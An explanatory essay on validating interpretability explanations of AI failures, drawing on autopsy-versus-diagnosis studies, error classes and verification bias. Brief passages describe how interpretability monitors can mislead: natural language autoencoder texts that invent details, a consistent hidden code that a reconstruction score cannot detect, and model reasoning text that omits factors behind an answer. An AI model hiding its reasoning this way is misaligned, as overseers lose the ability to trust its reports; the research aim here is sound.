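# Checking explanations of AI model failures against independently known causes

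## What counts as a correct explanation of a model failure

An AI model fails when it produces an output, or a pattern of outputs, that its developers or users did not want. To find out why, developers can use an interpretability method, which draws on a model's inputs, gradients, activations or weights to account for its behaviour. The resulting explanation is a claim about what caused a particular failure, specific enough to be wrong. Such claims are hard to check because, as *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) notes, the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, so there is nothing to compare an explanation with directly. Medical diagnoses are hard to check for the same reason, and for over a century pathologists have checked them by performing autopsies and comparing the findings with the physicians' recorded diagnoses. Anyone who wants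 to check explanations of AI failures in a similar way first has to decide what counts as a correct explanation, which is not obvious.

### Four levels of cause

In an invented example, a user in Lyon asks an AI assistant to put a dentist's appointment on 03/04 into a calendar. The user means 3 April, but the assistant enters 4 March. Four engineers investigate. The first correctly reports that the input was ambiguous. According to W3C's *Date formats*, putting the month first is essentially an American habit, while most of Europe puts the day first. The second looks inside the model and finds that it represents the date as an American one. The third searches the training text and finds mostly American dates. The fourth discovers that the user's browser sent a language preference, which websites commonly use to work out a visitor's locale, but the product never passed it on to the model.

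All four answers are right, but they address different levels: the input, the model's internals, its training, and the serving system (everything the product wraps around the model). Each level needs its own test. An engineer can test the claim about the input by rewriting the date as "3 April" and running the request again. Testing the claim about internals requires changing the activations, testing the claim about training requires training a second model on a different mix of dates, and testing the claim about the serving system requires a product that forwards the locale. An examiner who marks "ambiguous input" wrong because the answer key lists "American training text" is rejecting a true statement, so the question has to specify the level. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues do this in a footnote, restricting "explanation" to claims that can be tested by editing the prompt and excluding claims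 about internal computation or training data.

Other researchers have made similar distinctions. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods by whether they attribute an output to input features, training examples or internal components. Its scheme does not include the serving system. In biology, Niko Tinbergen proposed in 1963 that "why does the animal do this?" is four questions, about function, evolution, mechanism and development over a lifetime. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes how researchers have adapted these questions to machines.

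Real failures have this layered structure too. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) investigated early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Output from a tool that turns activations into English text suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. The team then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. Both explanations can be correct, because the first describes the model's internals and the second describes its training.

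*Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) presents a model in which a sufficient cause is a set of conditions that together produce an outcome, and each condition in the set is a component cause. *The causal pie model* (Wensink, Westendorp and Baudisch, 2014) illustrates this with a household light, which needs a bulb, a wire, a closed switch, a grid and a power source. The light goes out if any of the five is removed, so each is fully responsible and the system contains "500% causality". On this view, it makes no sense to ask which one is the main cause.

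In the calendar case, an unambiguous date would have prevented the error, and a forwarded locale probably would have too. The training text produced the internal representation, so an engineer who has found either has found part of the same causal chain. An explanation that names only one component is therefore incomplete, which is a lesser fault than being false. Tests that remove a suspected cause also need care, because the same failure may have more than one sufficient cause. For example, if the assistant's standing instructions included sample dates in American order, a model retrained on European text might still enter 4 March, and a hasty grader would wrongly rule out the training data.

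The cases in a sample also determine which causes are visible. Wensink and colleagues give the example of phenylketonuria, a metabolic disease that requires both a mutated gene and a diet containing a certain amino acid. All human diets contain it, so genes account for all the variation in who falls ill. On an imaginary planet where everyone carried the mutation and diets differed, diet would account for all of it. Likewise, if every date in a test set is ambiguous, ambiguity cannot distinguish the failures from the successes, so an auditor who searches for correlates of failure will miss it.

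### Plausible, faithful, useful

Even at a fixed level, people ask different things of an explanation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to a human, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. Suppose the assistant answers "why March?" by saying that the dentist's website uses American dates. That answer is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the model never had access to the website. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who is given a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind in this case, because nothing prompts the judge to doubt it. The reasoning text that many models write before an answer carries the same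 risk. *State over Tokens* (2025) collects evidence that this text can omit factors that affected the answer.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give a tighter definition for explanations of internals. An explanation is faithful when the role it assigns to an internal state is the role that state plays in producing the output. In their example, Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The proposed explanation was that the model first activates a representation of Texas and from there reaches "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas representation with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, the swap would probably not have produced that answer. One weakness of the test is that the representations came from a substitute model built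 to imitate the original, although the changed answer came from the original.

Experiments this direct are rare. Researchers cannot observe a model's decision process itself, so they measure faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that the results can vary across tasks and models. The same observations can also fit two explanations. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), Lee, Liu and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training data contain only male doctors, and a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine article in Spanish. The neuron might respond to "doctor", which would be a bias, or to "male", which would be correct grammar. The training data cannot distinguish these explanations. That requires cases where the two explanations predict different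 behavior, such as a man who is not a doctor, so Lee and colleagues want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

A third property is whether an explanation helps to fix the failure, which is separate from whether it is faithful. A gene causes phenylketonuria, but doctors treat the disease by changing the patient's diet. Similarly, "mostly American training text" may be a faithful explanation of the calendar error but not much help in fixing it, since retraining the model costs far more than passing it the user's locale. An unfaithful explanation can also lead to a working fix. An engineer who wrongly suspects that the slash character garbles the input will recommend writing months as words, and the error will disappear.

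Obvious fixes also need testing before the explanations behind them get credit. Kaye (2026), in *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations*, had five small open models convert dates, times and numbers between English and German conventions while translating. Mean accuracy was 50.3% with a plain instruction to translate and 49.8% when the prompt named the locales. Written hints about the conventions raised it only to between 53% and 54%. Kaye's scoring accepted both British and American readings of an ambiguous date, so the study does not settle the calendar case.

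### The methods

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a long vector of numbers that later layers build on. The methods below are white-box tools, meaning they read or change these internals. A black-box tool uses only the model's inputs and outputs.

Gradient attribution uses the gradient ∇ₓf(x) to measure how much the output f would shift if each part of the input x changed slightly. Zhang and colleagues point out that this takes one or a few passes through the model, while removing the parts of an input one by one takes at least one run per part. For images, the scores form a saliency map that highlights the most influential regions.

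A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to reconstruct an activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of learned directions, called features. A person or another model then labels each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction and does not test the labels, so a label may describe something that merely accompanies what the feature does.

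The logit lens needs no training. It treats an activation from a middle layer as if it were the last layer's output and lists the tokens that would then be most likely. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, writes it as top_k(W_U norm(h)), where h is the activation and W_U is the matrix that converts a final activation into a score for every token.

An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about a model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) insert the activations at placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt. They train the oracle on about a million examples with known answers, including questions about a system prompt it cannot see. An engineer could then ask which date format an activation encodes. The engineer would need to check the answer, because in one experiment in *Current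 Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, correct answers seemed mostly to restate keywords near the chosen token.

A natural language autoencoder consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a short English text z, and the reconstructor turns z back into a vector. Training minimises the average squared distance between h and the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the texts become more informative during training but also contain invented details. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, likewise found that the texts grew better at predicting behaviour while unsupported details increased. Denamganaï proved that no reconstruction score can rule out such details. If the verbaliser replaced the words in every text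 according to a consistent code, and the reconstructor undid the code, the score would stay the same but a human reader would take in false claims.

Steering and activation patching both change a model's activations during a run. In steering, an engineer adds a vector to the activations and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used steering to change the end of a rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" or "house", and succeeded about half the time. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. If copying an activation from a request with a French address into a request without one changes the answer from 4 March to 3 April, that activation carries information the answer depends on.

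### Terms from diagnostic testing

A reference standard is the independent finding against which someone judges a diagnosis or an explanation. Suppose that engineers trace 1,000 failures to their causes and find malformed training data behind 100 of them. An interpretability tool has already produced an explanation for each failure. These invented counts compare the two:

| | Engineers found malformed data | Engineers found another cause | Total |
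|---|---|---|---|
| Tool named malformed data | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Tool named another cause | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of cases that truly have the cause, here 10%. Sensitivity is the share of those cases in which the tool names the cause, 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of the remaining cases in which the tool does not name the cause, 810 of 900, or 90%. A developer judging a new explanation needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of the tool's malformed-data explanations that are correct, 80 of 170, or 47%. The negative predictive value is the share of cases without malformed data among those where the tool names something else, 810 of 830, or 98%.

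A tool's predictive values depend on prevalence, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. With sensitivity s, specificity c and prevalence p, the positive predictive value is sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)). This value would rise to 89% if malformed data caused half of all failures, and fall to 7% if it caused 1% of them. A tool that does well on test models, half of which have a planted cause, may therefore mislead in production, where that cause is rare.

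Specificity depends on how plausible the wrong answers are. Denamganaï had an AI judge rank true accounts of conversations against fluent alternatives that changed one or two claims, using only the texts from natural language autoencoders. On a scale where 0% is the score with shuffled evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking, the judge scored 12% for one model and about 25% for another. With the transcript itself, it scored 92% or more. Yet for the first model, the same texts were enough to identify which conversation an account described, with scores of 58% or more. The tool would have seemed reasonably accurate if the test had used only far-fetched alternatives.

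The autopsy is an instructive reference standard because a physician records a diagnosis and treats the patient for it before the pathologist's examination, so nobody can adjust the diagnosis to fit the findings. Psychologists rely on the same order in the choice-blindness experiments that Šekrst and Geld discuss. Participants picked the more attractive of two faces, the experimenters secretly swapped the faces, and many participants then justified a choice they had not made. The experimenters knew this because they had recorded the original choice. With Claude Opus 4.6's Russian replies, the hypothesis also came before the malformed data was found, but one success does not give an error rate. Hospitals can count how often diagnosis and autopsy disagree across many deaths, including those where the physicians felt sure.

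## What autopsies show about diagnoses made before death

In 1912 Richard Cabot, a physician in Boston, published one of the first large comparisons of this kind, a study of 3,000 autopsy reports in which he found "a goodly number" of what he called classic mistakes in diagnosis. *The Case of Richard Cabot* (Clinical Methods, 1990) recounts that when a physician in Chicago objected to his pessimism, Cabot replied that anyone who had an independent pathologist check 3,000 of their own diagnoses would find the facts no less unpleasant. Even careful examinations often missed acute pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart, and the best diagnosticians sometimes overlooked a narrowed heart valve. Cabot said the comparison was fair because the pathologist was unprejudiced and examined tissue and bacteria in every case.

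Few American hospitals could have repeated Cabot's study. According to *The Autopsy Crisis Reexamined* (Hill and Anderson, 1991), only three major hospitals performed autopsies on as many as 40% of their dead in 1912, and the usual figure was 10% to 15%. Studies like Cabot's led other physicians to press for more autopsies, and by 1950 the national rate had reached half of all hospital deaths. It then fell to about 12% by the late 1980s, as many doctors came to believe that modern technology already provided all the answers.

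*The value of the autopsy in three medical eras* (Goldman, Sayson and colleagues, 1983) tested that belief with random samples of 100 autopsies each from 1960, 1970 and 1980 at one teaching hospital. The hospital acquired ultrasound, radionuclide scans and computed tomography over that period. In all three years, about 10% of the autopsies revealed a missed major diagnosis that, if known, might have led doctors to change the treatment and prolong the patient's life. Another 12% revealed one that would not have changed the treatment. *The Value of the Autopsy*, a letter by Shapiro, Warburton and colleagues responding to the study, cited a similar rate from a 1919 survey of 600 autopsies, which found an 8% rate of "gross errors" of omission.

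Although the error rate stayed constant, the kinds of mistakes changed. Kidney disease and pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) caused fewer of the deaths in 1980 than before, while bacterial, viral and fungal infections caused more. Doctors missed these infections 24% of the time. Goldman and colleagues also found that over-reliance on the new scans occasionally contributed to a missed diagnosis. The error rate can therefore stay the same despite real progress on particular diseases, if the patients who die later have conditions that are harder to recognise.

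### The Goldman classes

Goldman distinguished missed diagnoses that mattered for survival from those that did not, and this became the standard way to grade discordance, the disagreement between a diagnosis and the reference standard. *The autopsy is not dead* (Vignau and Milikowski, 2023) describes in detail two cases from a Miami hospital that illustrate this distinction.

The first patient, a 50-year-old woman, had a heart attack and a stroke. Her doctors found no blocked coronary arteries, gave her an anti-clotting drug and discharged her. Two months later she died of a much larger heart attack. The pathologist found a five-centimetre ovarian cancer of a type known for causing blood clots. Vignau and Milikowski put the case in class I, because earlier treatment of the cancer might have changed the outcome. The second patient, a 66-year-old man, had symptoms of Guillain-Barré syndrome,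 a nerve disease, and received treatment for it. Scans later revealed abdominal masses, but he became too ill for a biopsy. The autopsy showed an aggressive lymphoma that had spread to his brain and accounted for his symptoms. This was a class II error, because he had deteriorated so fast that the correct diagnosis would probably not have saved him.

The woman's doctors correctly diagnosed a heart attack but missed the condition that caused it, which was the one they could have treated. The Goldman scheme counts this as a serious error, although in terms of component causes their account was incomplete rather than false. Anyone adapting the scheme to AI failures will have to decide whether to count an explanation as a miss when it identifies a real cause but not the more useful one immediately behind it.

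The table gives the full scheme as Wittschieber, Klauschen and colleagues applied it in Berlin (*Who Is at Risk for Diagnostic Discrepancies?*, 2012). The first two examples are the Miami cases, and the others are invented.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Missed major diagnosis related to the death; treatment could have prolonged life or cured the patient | An undetected ovarian cancer leads to a fatal heart attack |
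| II | Missed major diagnosis related to the death; treatment would not have prolonged life | A lymphoma resembles a nerve disease in a patient already too ill to treat |
| III | Missed minor diagnosis, not directly related to the death, that needed treatment or would eventually have affected the patient's prospects | A patient who dies of a stroke also had a painful stomach ulcer |
| IV | Missed minor diagnosis that doctors could not have detected, but which may matter for genetics or epidemiology | A patient who dies of pneumonia also had a tiny, symptomless thyroid cancer |
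| V | No discordance | Doctors diagnosed a heart attack and the pathologist confirms it |
| VI | Unclassifiable | The patient's records are missing |

A case with several discrepancies goes into the most serious class that applies. Researchers usually agree on the first two classes but define the minor ones differently. Vignau and Milikowski, for example, reserve class III for diseases linked to the terminal illness, so the stomach ulcer would fall into their class IV. This makes it hard to compare rates of minor errors across studies.

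Class I also requires a judgement about how the patient would have fared with the right treatment, so the rate depends on how treatable the patients were as well as on how well their doctors diagnosed them. *The Autopsy as an Outcome and Performance Measure* (Shojania, Burton and McDonald, 2002) lists a Canadian series of 52 children who died in an emergency department. Doctors had missed major diagnoses in 15% of cases, but none of these counted as class I. The likely reason is that a high proportion of the children died of cardiac arrest, so a correct diagnosis would probably not have saved them.

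A doctor can make a class I "error" without being careless, as the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) notes in *Autopsy as an Outcome and Performance Measure*, its summary of that review, which it commissioned. Some discrepancies come from misread tests or a failure to consider enough possible diagnoses, but others come from the limits of current technology or a disease with unusual symptoms. Wittschieber and colleagues avoid the term "diagnostic error" for this reason.

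### Whether diagnosis has improved

Goldman's three samples were too small to settle whether doctors had improved. With 100 autopsies per year, the 95% confidence interval for the class I rate runs from 4% to 16% in 1960 and from 6% to 19% in 1980, so a substantial change could have escaped notice. Researchers at two European university hospitals repeated the exercise, again with 100 autopsies per year. These are the class I rates that Shojania and colleagues tabulate for all three hospitals:

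| Hospital | Year | Share of deaths with autopsy | Class I rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Bent Brigham, Boston | 1960 | 75% | 8% (4–16%) |
| | 1970 | 71% | 12% (7–20%) |
| | 1980 | 38% | 11% (6–19%) |
| Christian-Albrechts University, Germany | 1959 | 88% | 7% (3–14%) |
| | 1969 | 82% | 12% (7–20%) |
| | 1979 | 58% | 12% (7–20%) |
| | 1989 | 36% | 11% (6–19%) |
| Zurich University | 1972 | 94% | 16% (10–25%) |
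| | 1982 | 89% | 9% (4–17%) |
| | 1992 | 89% | 7% (3–14%) |

In Boston and at the German hospital, class I errors did not become rarer, but the share of deaths with an autopsy fell by about half or more. The Zurich hospital kept performing autopsies on about nine in ten patients who died, and its class I rate fell by more than half. Three hospitals are too few to establish a pattern, but the contrast suggests that the constant rates at the other two may partly reflect a change in which deaths went to autopsy.

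To separate the two effects, Shojania and colleagues pooled the literature. Their refined analysis, published with Goldman in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2003, covers 53 autopsy series from a 40-year period. The median rate of major errors (classes I and II together) was 23.5% across the 42 series that reported them, with a range of 4.1% to 49.8%. The median rate of class I errors was 9.0% across the 37 series that reported them, with a range of 0% to 20.7%.

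The range is wide because the series differ in many ways besides their dates. The team therefore used logistic regression, which models the log-odds of an error as a sum of separate contributions:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × decade + β₂ × autopsy rate + further terms

Here p is the probability that an autopsy reveals an error, and the researchers estimate each β from the data. The further terms cover the country, important features of each study's method, and the case mix (the kind of patient, such as general, adult medical, surgical, paediatric or intensive care). The coefficient β₁ describes how error rates changed over time between series that were alike in these other respects.

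After these adjustments, major errors fell by 19.4% per decade (95% interval 1.8% to 33.8%) and class I errors by 33.4% (8.4% to 51.6%). These are relative decreases, so a hospital with a class I rate of 9% would have a rate of about 6% a decade later and 4% a decade after that. The size of the fall is uncertain. In AHRQ's 2002 version of the analysis, class I errors fell by 26.2% per decade, but this decrease was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). The decrease in major errors was significant in both versions.

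The team also used the model to estimate how often autopsies at a contemporary US hospital would reveal errors. If the hospital autopsied 5% of deaths, roughly the national average, 24.4% of the autopsies would reveal a major error and 6.7% a class I error. If it autopsied every death, the figures would be 8.4% and 4.1%. These lower figures are an extrapolation, since few hospitals autopsy nearly all the patients who die, but they are the better guide to how often doctors miss something important. On that estimate, about one in 25 patients who die in hospital has an undetected condition whose treatment might have prolonged life.

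Wittschieber and colleagues later found a similar decline within a single city. They randomly selected autopsies from 3,299 performed on adults at Berlin's Charité hospital, taking 300 for each of 1993, 1998, 2003 and 2008, and 600 for 1988, half from East Berlin and half from West Berlin. Two pathologists compared each autopsy report with the diagnosis on the request form, and a senior pathologist settled disagreements. On the form, the treating doctor had to give the sequence of events leading to death, such as a clot in a leg vein, then a clot in the lungs, then heart failure. The class I rate fell from 25.8% in 1988 to 10.7% in 2008. Wittschieber and colleagues report this as a 15.1% reduction, but 15.1 is the difference in percentage points. The relative reduction was 59%, or about 36% per decade, which is close to the pooled estimate.

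The starting level in Berlin was much higher than in Boston or Zurich, and the method may explain some of the difference. A request form holds less information than a full medical record, so a doctor may have known of a condition without writing it down. Over the same period, minor discrepancies doubled from 16.4% to 33.0% of cases. Wittschieber and colleagues suggest that pathologists may have begun to record them more carefully. The grading rule could also have contributed, because a case with both a major and a minor discrepancy counts only as major, but the same case counts as minor once doctors stop missing the major disease.

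### Intensive care and recent series

Constant monitoring and many tests could make surprises at autopsy less common among intensive-care patients, but these patients also have the most complicated illnesses. In the adult intensive-care series that Shojania and colleagues list, class I rates range from 4.1% at a hospital in Gloucestershire, England, to 12% at six hospitals for US military veterans. Most of their series of general inpatients fall within about the same range, and Wittschieber and colleagues found no significant difference between the two settings in Berlin.

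Combes, Mokhtari and colleagues (2004) followed one Paris intensive care unit prospectively for three years and compared diagnoses with autopsy findings at monthly meetings of clinicians and pathologists. According to HospiMedica's *Autopsies of ICU Deaths Show Missed Diagnoses* (2004), the unit treated 1,492 patients, of whom 315 died and 167 had an autopsy. Major discrepancies appeared in 31.7% of the autopsies, and Wittschieber and colleagues put the class I rate at 10.2%. Many of the class I patients had weakened immune systems and opportunistic infections. Infections were also the growing problem in Goldman's 1980 sample. Successful medicine contributes to these infections. Organ transplants, for example, keep patients alive but require drugs that suppress the immune system.

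The rate of missed findings remains near 10% in more recent figures from well-equipped hospitals. Marshall and Milikowski (2017), in *Comparison of clinical diagnoses and autopsy findings*, reviewed six years of autopsies and found that nearly 10% revealed something unknown before death that could have affected treatment or survival.

Two series published since 2024 report much higher rates in settings with fewer resources. *Comparison of Ante-Mortem Clinical Diagnosis and Final Autopsy Diagnosis* (Nevondo, Kekana and colleagues, 2024) covers 267 autopsies performed from 2013 to 2018 at an academic centre in Pretoria, South Africa. Of these, 152 had complete records and a clear cause of death. Among the 152, 45 (29.6%) were class I and 6 (4.0%) were class II, while 92 (60.5%) confirmed the clinical diagnosis. A third of the patients were children, and about a quarter came from obstetrics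 and gynaecology, because South Africa requires an autopsy after every maternal death. The study did not record how much time doctors had to investigate, so some patients may have arrived too late for a diagnosis.

The other series concerns adults with HIV who died between 2014 and 2019 at a hospital for tropical diseases in Manaus, Brazil. In *Clinicopathological diagnostic concordance among autopsied adults living with HIV*, Martins, Almeida and colleagues (2026) identified 1,318 deaths and 130 autopsies, 101 of which met their criteria. Two evaluators graded each case independently. They placed 48 cases, nearly half, in class I, and only 37 cases had no discrepancy. Most of the patients had advanced immune damage, and infections accounted for 37 of the 48 class I errors.

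Martins and colleagues also report results by disease, which show a pattern hidden in the overall rate. Doctors named tuberculosis as the underlying cause of death in 31 patients, but pathologists found it in 16, including 13 of those 31. The doctors' sensitivity for tuberculosis was therefore 81%, but their positive predictive value was only 42%. Doctors named histoplasmosis, a fungal infection that can resemble tuberculosis, in only three patients. They were right each time, but pathologists found it in 11, so the doctors' sensitivity was 27%. Doctors in Manaus evidently overdiagnosed a common disease and often missed a less familiar one that needs different drugs. Counts by cause could similarly show whether an interpretability tool gives one familiar explanation too often.

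### Doctors' confidence and the autopsy result

If doctors knew when they were likely to be wrong, hospitals could reserve autopsies for the doubtful cases. Several studies have therefore compared doctors' stated certainty with the autopsy findings.

Britton (1974), in *Diagnostic errors discovered at autopsy*, studied 400 consecutive deaths in a department of internal medicine. Autopsies were done in 383 of them (96%), so doctors had little opportunity to choose which cases to send. The doctors had named the correct main cause of death in 57% of cases and the wrong one in 30%, and had reached no definite diagnosis in the other 13%. Errors were rarer when they had called a diagnosis "fairly certain" than when they had called it "probable". Yet among patients under 70, 15% of the fairly certain diagnoses were wrong, and Shojania and colleagues give the figure for patients over 70 as 34%.

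Other studies that asked doctors how sure they were of the diagnosis had similar results. Cameron and McGoogan (1981) found in Scotland that doctors' confidence matched the rate of confirmation fairly closely, but about a quarter of the "fairly certain" diagnoses were wrong. Shojania and colleagues summarise a 1959 survey of 75 hospitals in England and Wales, in which disagreement with the autopsy became more common as certainty fell, but was still 16% among the diagnoses doctors were most confident in. The best result in their review comes from Leiden, in the Netherlands, where major errors occurred in 4% of the cases doctors considered certain, 15% of the probable ones and 46% of the uncertain ones.

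Two later studies found no useful relationship between doctors' certainty and the errors autopsies revealed. In 1984 and 1985, Landefeld and colleagues asked doctors at a university hospital and a community hospital in Massachusetts to predict how likely an autopsy was to reveal something unexpected. Shojania and colleagues report that these predictions were not significantly related to the class I and II errors found. *Should we confirm our clinical diagnostic certainty by autopsies?* (Podbregar, Voga and Krivec, 2001) reviewed 126 autopsies from a medical intensive care unit and found fatal but potentially treatable errors in 8.7% of cases with complete certainty, 10.0% with minor uncertainty and 10.5% with major uncertainty. There were only 12 such errors, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship, though probably not one as steep as in Leiden.

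The studies may disagree because they measured different things. Britton's study and Cameron and McGoogan's study checked whether the diagnosis in which the doctor expressed confidence was correct. Podbregar and colleagues counted any new finding that would probably have changed the treatment and outcome, including conditions the doctors had never considered. A doctor can be rightly certain that a patient had pneumonia and still miss a clot in the lungs, so confidence in one diagnosis is weak evidence about what else might be present. An engineer who correctly finds one cause of an AI failure and stops looking could likewise be confident in that cause and miss others.

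Even where doctors' confidence best predicts errors, it cannot replace checking. Applying the Leiden percentages to the number of cases at each confidence level (185 certain, 54 probable and 50 uncertain) gives about 38 major errors. A hospital that autopsied only the uncertain cases would find 23 of them, and one that also autopsied the probable cases would find 31. It would still miss the remaining seven or so, nearly a fifth, because doctors had rated those diagnoses certain.

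## Biases in comparing diagnoses with autopsies

Very few patients who die in hospital now have an autopsy, and those who do are far from a random sample. Hoyert (2023), in *Autopsies in the United States in 2020*, reports that the share of US deaths that led to an autopsy fell from 19.1% in 1972 to 7.4% in 2020, when it was 3.1% for hospital inpatients. Nearly every homicide still leads to an autopsy, as do about half of suicides and accidents, while hospitals request far fewer than they once did. As a result, disease caused 91% of deaths in 2020 but only 37% of autopsied deaths. Autopsies were also much more common among people who died between 15 and 24 (62.6%) than among those who died at 85 or older (0.6%).

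### Which deaths reach the pathologist

Outside legal cases, a doctor normally has to ask the family for permission to do an autopsy. *Cause of death and the autopsy rate in an elderly population* cites Dutch evidence that doctors often do not ask because they assume they already know the cause of death. In the intensive care unit that Podbregar and colleagues studied, patients with a very uncertain diagnosis and no chronic disease accounted for 15 of the 126 deaths with an autopsy and one of the 144 without. Verification bias is the distortion that arises when checked cases differ like this from unchecked ones.

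A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Doctors at a hospital make 1,000 diagnoses in patients who later die. They are confident about 800, of which 5% are wrong, and unsure about 200, of which 40% are wrong. Pathologists autopsy 10% of the confident group and 80% of the unsure group.

| | Confident | Unsure | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Wrong diagnoses | 40 | 80 | 120 (12%) |
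| Autopsies | 80 | 160 | 240 |
| Errors the autopsies reveal | 4 | 64 | 68 (28% of autopsies) |
| Errors revealed ÷ chance of autopsy | 40 | 80 | 120 (12% of diagnoses) |

The autopsies show an error rate of 28%, more than twice the true rate. An analyst who knows each group's chance of autopsy can undo the distortion by dividing by that chance, as in the last row, so that each error in the confident group counts ten times and each error in the unsure group 1.25 times. If πᵢ is the chance that case i had of going to autopsy and N is the number of diagnoses, then

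estimated error rate = (1/N) × Σ (1/πᵢ), summed over the errors that the autopsies reveal.

The corrected figure is less precise than it looks because the 40 errors in the confident group are extrapolated from four autopsies. Two more or two fewer by chance would move the estimate to 14% or 10%. The method also assumes that, within each group, right and wrong diagnoses are equally likely to be autopsied. Suppose the doctors had unrecorded doubts about some of their "confident" cases, so that pathologists examined 20% of the wrong diagnoses in that group instead of 10%. The same weights would then give 16%. If a group has no chance of autopsy, weighting cannot correct for its absence.

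Selection can distort the figures for a single disease as well. Saracci's 1991 paper *Is necropsy a valid monitor of clinical diagnosis performance?* gives a simple worked example in which pathologists examine every patient with a clinical diagnosis of cancer but only one in three of the others. The autopsies therefore reveal only three of the nine cancers that doctors missed, and the doctors' sensitivity for cancer appears to be 96% when it is really 90%. Their specificity appears to be 87% when it is really 95%.

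Assuming that every unexamined diagnosis was right would be the opposite mistake. In the invented hospital, that assumption gives 68 errors in 1,000 diagnoses, or 6.8%. When Saracci applied it to Goldman's Boston samples, the class I rates of 8%, 12% and 11% became 6%, 8.5% and 4.2% of all deaths, which suggests that diagnosis had improved by 1980. Saracci presented this as one possible reading, since the trend depends on how many errors there were among the unexamined deaths. Zero is implausible, because autopsies reveal some errors even when doctors were certain of the diagnosis.

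AHRQ's review estimated the effect of selection by comparing hospitals with different autopsy rates. Shojania (2004), in *Autopsy Revelation*, explains that an autopsy rate of 100% leaves no room for selection, while a rate near zero means extreme selection. Each rise of ten percentage points in the autopsy rate went with a relative fall of 12% in major errors (p = 0.0003). For class I errors the fall was 7.8%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.18). If the class I figure held in Boston, where the autopsy rate dropped from 75% to 38%, selection alone would have raised the apparent class I rate by about a third. The class I rate of 11% in 1980 would have been about 8%, the same as in 1960, had the autopsy rate not fallen. The samples are too small to show whether Boston had no improvement, as this average relationship implies, or a clear one, as Saracci's assumption implies.

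The effect may be modest partly because doctors are not very good at choosing which deaths to investigate by autopsy. Shojania and colleagues describe a hospital in Edinburgh where errors were as common in autopsies that doctors considered unnecessary as in those they considered necessary. In Bergen, doctors rated an autopsy as essential in only 45% of the cases they called uncertain. AHRQ concluded that clinicians cannot reliably predict which autopsies will reveal something important. This makes it harder for a hospital to find its errors, but it also makes the sample less biased than it would be if doctors chose well.

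Families and paperwork also affect which deaths are autopsied. *Clinical diagnoses vs. autopsy findings in early deceased septic patients* (Driessen, Latten and colleagues, 2020) covers 97 patients with sepsis who died within 48 hours of entering intensive care in Maastricht. Staff routinely asked every family for permission to do an autopsy, but most refused, and only 32 patients had one. The source of infection was unknown in 36% of the autopsy group and 15% of the others, so harder cases were over-represented even though doctors did not choose which families to ask.

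*Closing the gap* (Partida Contreras, Darcy and colleagues, 2026) found that autopsies at a teaching hospital in El Paso, Texas, fell from 3.9% of adult inpatient deaths in 2019 to 0.57% in 2025. The share of families giving consent hardly changed, but the share of consents that led to an autopsy fell from 52% to 8%. A third of the consent forms from the last three years were incomplete, some because they lacked an identifier or a signature. A missing signature probably has little to do with how difficult the diagnosis was, so losing autopsies after consent may not add much bias. But the hospital performed only four autopsies in 2025, too few to estimate any error rate.

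Hospitals also select themselves into the published data. Shojania and colleagues suggest that researchers may not bother to publish very low error rates, while hospitals with very high rates may suppress them or never do the study.

Saracci's remedy is to perform autopsies on all patients who die or on a random sample of them. The sampling fraction can differ between groups, such as age bands, as long as the researchers fix it in advance. These fractions also supply the weights for the correction above. The researchers should record the characteristics of every selected patient who did not have an autopsy, and the reason. Saracci expected a moderately sized unbiased sample to be much more useful than a very large biased one.

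### Patients who survive

Even if a hospital autopsied every patient who died, it could misjudge how well its doctors diagnose, because the count would omit the patients who lived. AHRQ argues that the right denominator is all patients treated during the period. Podbregar's unit treated 1,331 patients, of whom 270 died, and its 126 autopsies revealed 12 fatal diagnostic errors in which the disease was potentially treatable. That is 9.5% of the autopsies and 0.9% of the patients. Neither figure measures how often the unit's doctors missed treatable disease, because the 1,061 survivors include patients whom doctors diagnosed correctly and saved, and perhaps others who recovered despite a wrong diagnosis.

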